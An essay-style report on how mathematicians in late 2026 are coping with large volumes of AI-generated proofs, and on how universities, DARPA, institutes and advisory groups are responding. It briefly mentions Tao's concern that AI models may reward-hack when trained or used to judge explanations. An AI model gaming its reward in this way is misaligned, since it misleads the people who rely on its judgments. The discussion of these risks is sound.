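On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it tried. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company sorted the manuscripts into families, in which a main result can appear with companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. Most results came from a single prompt, and the average one took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

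About 45 percent of OpenAI's papers came with Lean code, according to Buzzard's blog, Xena. Readers of the others had to trust the model or check the argument themselves. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others and said it had found the problems in an internal audit.

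That makes 17 faulty manuscripts, or 2.4 percent, within a day. Mowshowitz argues that the checking must have been fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found more. His argument is persuasive for the results that experts rushed to read, but much weaker for papers that nobody had opened.

Readers made slow progress. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found only seven relevant and only one with a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the roughly 40 pages of abstracts. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favorite problems.

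The quality of the writing varied a good deal. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calls some of the texts AI garbage and says he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other authors better than earlier AI work did. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished articles. Peter Woit of Columbia University complains in *Slopocalypse* that the collection was too disorganized to search, and asks why nobody at the company had told a model to organize it.

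The amount of reading is large but not impossible. If a specialist needed a month to digest each manuscript, all 722 would take one person about 60 years, or 722 people a month. More than 8,000 mathematicians had signed a protest about OpenAI's handling of the Navier–Stokes problem, so the profession has enough people. But perhaps only a dozen of them can read a given paper easily, and they have their own work to finish. Tao's incentive gap also applies, because the credit for being first has already gone to the model.

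### Results that experts took up quickly

Computer scientists responded much faster when OpenAI and Anthropic each released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, set a minimum for the work needed to solve certain logic puzzles.

GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that the two companies' models produced almost identical proofs on the same day, 16 October. Three scientists then spent ten days making OpenAI's version easier to read. Lance Fortnow reported on a blog he shares with Bill Gasarch that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days of the release.

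Many researchers were already working out the consequences. In a 1 November post in *Computational Complexity*, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) assumed that the companies' proofs were correct. The consequences were extensive because, by Anthropic's estimate, more than 800 papers had relied on the hypothesis. A typical paper showed that if the hypothesis is true, some other problem has no fast algorithm.

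Brunner and colleagues showed that much of this work can be recovered by assuming the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a 1990 conjecture that they still consider plausible. Suppose that a known method turns every logic puzzle of size s into a scheduling problem of size N = s². If an algorithm could solve the scheduling problem in 2^(N^0.49) steps, it would solve the original puzzle in about 2^(s^0.98) steps. The Satisfiability Hypothesis rules this out because the power of s is below one, so the old argument still works, with a slightly weaker conclusion. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) bases such results on a different assumption.

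Mathematicians can work out some consequences of the new algorithm from its running time alone, without understanding how it works. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) treats the refutation as a claim by the two companies and examines whether it would affect a group of problems about networks. Most of those problems require a connected solution, and expressing that condition for a network of n points takes about n log n variables. The exponent n/√log n in OpenAI's bound then becomes roughly n√log n, which is worse than trying all 2^n sets of points.

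*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* shows that the algorithm can also count, for every number j, the assignments that meet exactly j conditions. This refutes a second conjecture, the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis. Experts could also have refuted it by combining the companies' theorem with an older result, but neither company's paper mentions it.

Readers also have to check which version of a theorem Lean has verified. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, the Lean proof gives a slightly weaker time bound than OpenAI's paper does. The weaker bound still refutes the exponential time hypothesis, but anyone who needs the stronger one has to rely on the written argument.

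The October manuscripts included a faster way to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. For two tables with n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, because each of the n² entries in the answer requires n multiplications. Decades of work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and OpenAI's model reduced it to 2.25. When n doubles, the schoolbook method needs 8 times as many steps, the previous best needed about 5.2 times as many, and the new one needs about 4.8. (No one has yet found a case where it is faster in practice.)

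Outside researchers have since proved the new bound again, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Their proof is good evidence of digestion, because they had to rebuild the argument or find another, though they may have had help from AI, as Tao's group did with problem 1196. In November OpenAI also proved that no method has a lower exponent, although many experts had expected the exponent to be 2.

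Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists' calculations with it agree with experiment, but nobody had proved that the theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. On 26 October OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof, which it gave to a committee of five physicists instead of publishing. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* names them as David Gross, Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. In November the committee accepted the proof for the pure theory, which leaves out matter particles such as quarks, and released the proof's Lean code. Their assessment, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, found that the model's work did not properly credit the human work it rests on, an omission that checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed.

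Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that this is not the kind of existence the Millennium Prize requires. The official description of the problem excludes proofs by compactness unless other arguments establish properties of the limit. Compactness guarantees that some selection from a sequence of approximations converges, but it doesn't identify the limit. In the sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, for example, one selection of terms converges to 1 and another to −1. Jaffe wrote the official description with Edward Witten, so the committee can hardly have overlooked the condition. The dispute is about what the theorem achieves, which a valid certificate can't settle.

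### Whether famous results get more readers

These three results concern some of the best-known questions in their fields, and experts began reading them almost at once. Hundreds or even thousands of specialists are trying to understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Most of the October manuscripts show no sign of a similar effort. This supports the suspicion that famous problems attract readers, but their fame has not been enough for people to understand a proof.

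| Result | What people had to read | Progress by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture (July) | A formula short enough for a social media post | Mathematicians understood it quickly |
| Navier–Stokes problem (September) | A paper and Lean code that differ | Experts were still working through it in early November |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (October) | A paper that people had made more readable | Simpler proofs within days |
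| Yang–Mills theory (October) | Lean code, with the written proof held back | The committee had accepted it and was still working on an explanation |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | 17 million lines of Lean, later far fewer | Experts had only begun |

All five results were famous, but people understood those with short or carefully written proofs much sooner. OpenAI had also taken more care with some of its famous results. People edited the paper on the zeta function for readability, and the company published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families. Better writing may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of fame.

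Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney contrasts two results by Alpöge. Mathematicians learned from the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that they had been approaching the problem the wrong way. A month later Alpöge announced enormous progress on Hadamard matrices without indicating how he had made it. Hadamard matrices are square tables of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places, such as the table with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Anyone can check a table by comparing its rows, but the table may not show how somebody found it.

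The evidence about ordinary results is thin, partly because newspapers interview people about famous problems and would not have reported that a specialist worked through a minor manuscript in October. A fairer test would be to draw 40 of the 372 families at random, count the talks, simpler proofs and later uses after a year, and compare them with ordinary papers by people. Many of those papers also find few readers, but a paper by a person normally has at least an author who understands it, while an AI paper may start with no one who does.

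People felt behind even in a field that responded quickly. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, learned about the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis from his students. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category* that "the endless buffet continues" while researchers were still struggling to absorb earlier results.

### AI as the explainer

In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo says that AI is taking over solving, the glamorous part of research, and leaving people to verify and explain, but perhaps only until next year. Recent events partly support him. Marcus writes in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* that when OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, mathematicians had to find the counterexample in a long transcript and rewrite the argument as a proof. By October a model was writing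 hundreds of finished manuscripts. Woit reports that within hours of the Yang–Mills Lean code's release, outside groups were using AI agents to turn it into explanations people could read.

Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, told the Guardian that the AI proofs she had examined were inelegant and obscured their ideas. She said this is because companies train models to find answers, not to help people understand them. If she is right, the problem could disappear once companies change what they train for, although Tao's worry about reward hacking would remain. OpenAI has promised better exposition and citations in future releases, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

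The second round of First Proof came closest to a controlled test of AI exposition. Seven of the ten problems received at least one nearly publishable solution, but that figure counts the best of up to four attempts at each problem, so a reader who receives one AI paper should expect worse. The graders were also experts deciding whether a text was fit to publish, and a student might learn little from a paper that satisfies a referee.

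Such grades don't measure one advantage of AI, which is that a reader can question it. When a printed paper doesn't explain why it needs an assumption, the reader can ask a chatbot at any hour for an explanation at their level. The answer may be fluent but wrong, and Lean can help expose the error. If the reader deletes the assumption from the formal proof, Lean shows which steps no longer work. An AI tutor together with a formal proof might therefore teach some results better than their authors could. The forecast that explaining proofs will remain a human job looks weak, even though much of the AI writing released in October was poor.

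### What mathematicians want understanding for

If AI becomes better than people at explaining mathematics, people will still have to decide how much time to spend on understanding it. At the congress in Philadelphia in July, Tao spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* (Howlett, 2026) reports that he urged the audience to ask why they do mathematics at all. Two days later, Akshay Venkatesh, Ravi Vakil and Alex Kontorovich discussed the same question on a panel, recorded in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026).

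The Royal Society meeting in October returned to this question with more urgency. The organizers' note, reproduced in Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), lists the continuing importance of human understanding among the topics that more than 300 participants discussed. Ben Green of Oxford, who organized the meeting with Jonathan Keating, opened it by saying that a golden age was possible but that "much of what we value is under threat", according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026).

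Mathematicians give different reasons for valuing understanding. Impagliazzo says that people who solve a problem also share the thinking that led to the solution, which is often worth more than the solution itself. This is a strong reason as long as people will solve the next problem, but if AI solves that one too, they have less need of a method they can carry over. Benjamin Collas of Kyoto University, in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), calls theorems the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its product. In a joint letter in September, 25 Fields Medalists likewise called solving problems a proxy for insight, as The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports. On this view, better AI doesn't make understanding any less valuable.

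Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields Medalist, fears that people could lose their identity as thinking beings. He wept in October when OpenAI's release solved many of the problems he had been working on. He recovered quickly and now sees a chance for mathematicians to spend more time sharing what they know with other scientists, teachers and the public. That work depends on people who understand the mathematics, whoever first proved it.

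Keating wonders whether mathematics will become like particle physics, where hundreds of researchers work together to make sense of the results. No one on such a team has to understand everything. A very long proof might then pass Tao's test only if several people gave the talk, each taking questions on a different part.

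## What universities and institutes would have to change

Universities hire and promote mathematicians mostly for proving theorems, so anyone who spends a year explaining an AI system's proof takes a professional risk. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu, a student who attended the symposium's second day, quotes a friend as saying that "theorems are currency". Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI suggested at Stanford that books on the insights common to many solutions should carry more prestige, but Panidapu points out that the profession does not yet reward people for writing them. The speakers' more concrete proposals concerned teaching, tools and dealings with AI companies.

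### Teaching when AI can do the homework

Andrea Bertozzi, who leads the UCLA mathematics department's work on AI, presented an AI-driven grading tool. "The train is leaving the station and the students are driving the train," she said, according to The Stanford Daily. According to Panidapu, median homework scores in science and engineering courses are often close to 100 percent while exam scores fall. Panidapu also cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues of high school students learning mathematics. Students who practiced with an AI tutor did better during practice, but on a test without it they did worse than students who had never had one.

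Someone in the Stanford audience asked Tao how teaching should make room for proof digestion. Tao answered that teachers should give less weight to the correct answer, because AI can now solve almost any homework or exam question. He would use more presentations, projects and discussion, and thought the old kinds of assessment would work only in a room without AI. One project he described came from a Harvard professor, who had the whole class write a prompt to make an AI system solve the final exam. Teams of students invented test problems, wrote prompts and judged the answers. With the finished prompt, the AI solved about half of an exam from two years earlier, and Tao thought the students had learned a lot from writing it.

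UCLA was also trying a method that takes less staff time. Students take a computer-graded quiz, and anyone who gets a question wrong has to wait 48 hours before trying again. They can try as often as they like, so a mistake only delays them. Tao said that this made students less inclined to turn to AI right away. That is an impression from one university, and a comparison of later exam results would be more convincing. The quiz removes a reason to cheat, but it still rewards correct answers and doesn't test whether students can explain them.

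Talks and discussions test that, but they take much more of a teacher's time. A 20-minute conversation with each student in a course of 200 would take about 67 hours. Grading tools like UCLA's might free up some of that time.

Several mathematicians have since made proposals for doctoral students that are similar to Tao's. In September, the *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026), organized by Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications, brought together 24 mathematicians, including Ravi Vakil, to write recommendations for graduate programs. In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, Glickenstein (2026) wants programs to assess mathematical judgment explicitly. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) would rely more on talks, discussion and oral exams, and would no longer treat papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. Tao wrote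 in August that teachers should restrict AI quite tightly when they train young mathematicians.

### DARPA's Exponentiating Mathematics program

Bertozzi also spoke about UCLA's part in Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath), a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. DARPA wants to develop "an AI co-author capable of proposing and proving useful abstractions". These abstractions would mainly be lemmas, intermediate statements general enough to reuse elsewhere.

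DARPA's call for proposals, *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), gives two reasons why mathematics advances slowly: mathematicians have to break problems into lemmas by hand, and each lemma takes a long time to prove. Some teams in the program therefore build systems that propose lemmas and translate between ordinary language and a formal language such as Lean, while others design tests for those systems.

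The suggested test is to remove a lemma from a published paper and see whether the system can supply it. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, for example, depends on the lemma that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor. The product of all the primes on any finite list, plus 1, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors must be missing from the list. If the evaluators removed the lemma, the system would have to notice what was missing, state it formally, prove it and explain the proof in words. DARPA's target is success on 90 percent of the test problems, in a hundredth of the time a graduate student would need by hand. The program runs for three years, with an evaluation every six months. DARPA's call is for tests in the fields of the Navier–Stokes equations, the Riemann hypothesis and the P versus NP problem.

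DARPA chose 13 teams to develop AI for mathematics on 21 March 2026, according to UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI for Math* (2026). UCLA's team includes Bertozzi and Tao. Another team is working on translation between typeset papers and Lean. NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics* estimates that experts need between a day and several weeks to translate one page by hand.

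Companies overtook much of this plan within eight months. By late November they had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, proved the Riemann hypothesis and formalized whole books. DARPA's call says that improved understanding, "not mere technical correctness", drives mathematics forward. This is close to Tao's view, but the call's main targets are numbers of lemmas and hours.

A project at the University of California, Irvine, and the University of Southern California comes closer to measuring what people gain. With $2.6 million from DARPA, it will hold four-day workshops for about 20 mathematicians twice a year for three years. UC Irvine says small teams will work on open problems so that the researchers can see whether AI tools help them make progress. Open problems are a more realistic test than a missing lemma, but the results will be noisier. A team that has solved a problem with AI can't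 attempt it afresh without AI. If each team has four members, the six workshops will produce about 30 attempts, few enough for luck to matter a good deal.

### Institutes and the advice to stay involved

Deirdre Haskell, who directs the Fields Institute in Toronto, described its work on mathematical AI in her talk. The institute also tries to inform the public, and it announced a free lecture for the week after the symposium by Stephanie Dick of Simon Fraser University on the history behind today's AI (Fields Institute, 2026). Haskell recommended the lecture to anyone who had wondered why AI "seems to promise so much and deliver so unevenly".

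American institutes have concentrated on helping mathematicians use the tools. *The NSF Mathematics Institutes* (Roberts, 2026) describes a new institute at Carnegie Mellon University, directed by Jeremy Avigad, whose "innovation engineers" help mathematicians with computer reasoning. In October 2025 the institute helped run a week-long workshop for experts on differential equations and experienced Lean users. Kevin Buzzard, who joined by video, said that he and a specialist could write code together that neither could have written alone. The American Institute of Mathematics planned week-long workshops on AI in number theory, algebra and analysis. Institutes can adapt faster than departments because they can change the topic of a week-long workshop more easily than a department can change its tenured staff, whose appointments may last for decades.

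Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, urged mathematicians to "stay involved in the discussion". He called the wider public discussion "very ill-informed and full of hyper dystopianism" and criticized the "fetishization of benchmarks", the excitement online whenever an AI system passes another test. Mathematicians can help counter both the gloom and the hype by explaining what a result does and doesn't achieve.

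He has since joined a group that does this directly with the companies. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They and the company agreed to form an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. The members take no payment and promise to publish their recommendations, so anyone can compare their advice with what a company does. Their first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing a large number of new results. The group has no power over any company, but it lets mathematicians give advice before a release, when they might still influence it.

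### The Harvard recommendations

A second Harvard summit, held on 22 and 23 October 2026, considered who gets hired, which workshops and advisory groups do not change. It brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) states that producing theorems has been the main measure of achievement for decades, and that this measure no longer captures the work mathematics needs.

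| Area | Main recommendations |
|---|---|
| Hiring and promotion | Keep deep expertise central, but accept more kinds of evidence, such as explanatory videos and statements about communication |
| Review of people's work | Write the wider range of contributions into rubrics and recommendation letters |
| Exposition | Treat a readable version of a significant AI proof as an important contribution |
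| Shared libraries | Credit people who formalize mathematics and maintain common projects, with subject experts guiding the work |
| Early-career mathematicians | Give priority to their training and funding, and value a proof or partial result even if AI has produced the same one |
| AI companies | Build lasting partnerships that the mathematics community guides and that put people first, especially trainees |

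The advice on overlapping results would let a doctoral student keep credit for the expertise gained from working on a thesis problem that an AI system solves first. The report also suggests that departments might accept research statements that omit future plans. Planning five years of research is hard when AI may solve the problems within months, and applicants may not want to reveal their best ideas. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) warns that mathematicians may stop sharing ideas if most of the credit goes to whoever first produces a complete proof.

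That paper also proposes a consortium of universities and funders to provide AI tools with enforceable guarantees that unpublished ideas will stay private. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) expresses more distrust of companies than the Harvard report. It calls for public laboratories that are financially independent of industry, and for legal help for academics who work with companies. The sphere packing team could have used such help, because an AI system had completed a part of the project that the team was saving for a student.

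### What they do about the incentive gap

Several of the Harvard recommendations address Tao's incentive gap, the loss of reward for explaining a result once someone has proved it. The report recommends that the profession stop valuing the first proof of a result most, especially if AI tools can produce the argument with little work. It also suggests that a paper using a theorem cite whichever source will help readers most. If mathematicians followed this advice, a clear explanation could collect citations for decades, even if its author had proved nothing new.

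The report praises people who rewrite the proof of a "significant" result, but it gives less reason to spend a month on one of the hundreds of minor manuscripts that OpenAI released in October.

To give less credit for easy AI proofs, committees also need to know which proofs those are. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) points out that early-career applicants may hide AI help if they expect to lose credit for it. Journals may not provide this information either. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) sees a consensus forming that journals should judge the mathematics and ignore how much of it came from AI. Baker agrees, but asks who will then evaluate the mathematician.

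If one department changed what it rewards, its applicants would also gain little until many others did the same. A young mathematician may apply to a hundred departments, and if only five of them reward exposition, proving theorems is still the safer choice. One respondent quoted in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) thought people should try to understand AI's results, but saw an incentive to "get more results instead".

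### Who would judge the explanations?

Rewarding explanation requires people to judge it, and those people are already short of time. Tao said at Stanford that human referees could no longer handle the volume of papers written with AI, except perhaps for the most important results. The Harvard report says its changes may temporarily increase the burden on faculty.

If 400 people applied for a post and each sent a 15-minute video, one person would need 100 hours to watch them all. Committees now make the first cut much faster because, as Baker notes, they rely heavily on the prestige of the journals where applicants have published. The referees of those journals have already read the papers. A committee has time to question each of ten finalists for an hour, but it may still choose those finalists by the theorems they have proved.

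Written statements about communication are the easiest evidence to collect but also the easiest to fake, because a chatbot can write a good one. An applicant who doesn't understand a proof will struggle to answer questions about it in person. This is a reason to use the live discussions that Etingof and Gerovitch recommend, even though they take more effort.

Some of the time could come from refereeing. When a paper comes with a Lean proof, the referee can skip most of the line-by-line reading and concentrate on whether the paper explains anything. AI could take on more of the work, and *Hostages* (2026) argues that it will have to, because refereeing AI-written papers without AI, as some editorial boards recommend, is not feasible. But using AI to judge explanations invites the reward hacking that Tao warned about. The citation rule takes up the least of people's time, since those who judge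 an explanation have just used it. However, citations accumulate slowly, and a postdoc looking for a job next year can't wait for them.

The Harvard summit left discussion of publication for a later meeting, so its report has little on how journals should referee papers. But it recommends that authors understand their paper in detail and take responsibility for its claims, even if a proof assistant or AI system has checked them. This recommendation moves some of the work from referees back to authors, and resembles Tao's rule that authors should be able to give a talk on a result before they publish it.

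### What had changed by December

Few changes had actually been made by early December. UCLA had its quizzes by May, and DARPA had been paying for tools and tests since the spring. In October arXiv, the server where mathematicians post papers before publication, announced an updated rate limit policy, which *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) cites. Limiting submissions can slow the flow of papers, but it doesn't reward anyone for explaining them.

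No mathematics department appears to have announced new hiring rules based on the Harvard report. The summit came too late for many American departments, which collect applications in the autumn and had already advertised their posts. Elsewhere the proposals were still under discussion. *AI and mathematical research*, a lecture series page at Florida State University, lists a talk by Gigliola Staffilani of MIT on the report from the September summit. In the Netherlands, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) presents a draft national vision, published on 27 November for a workshop a week later.
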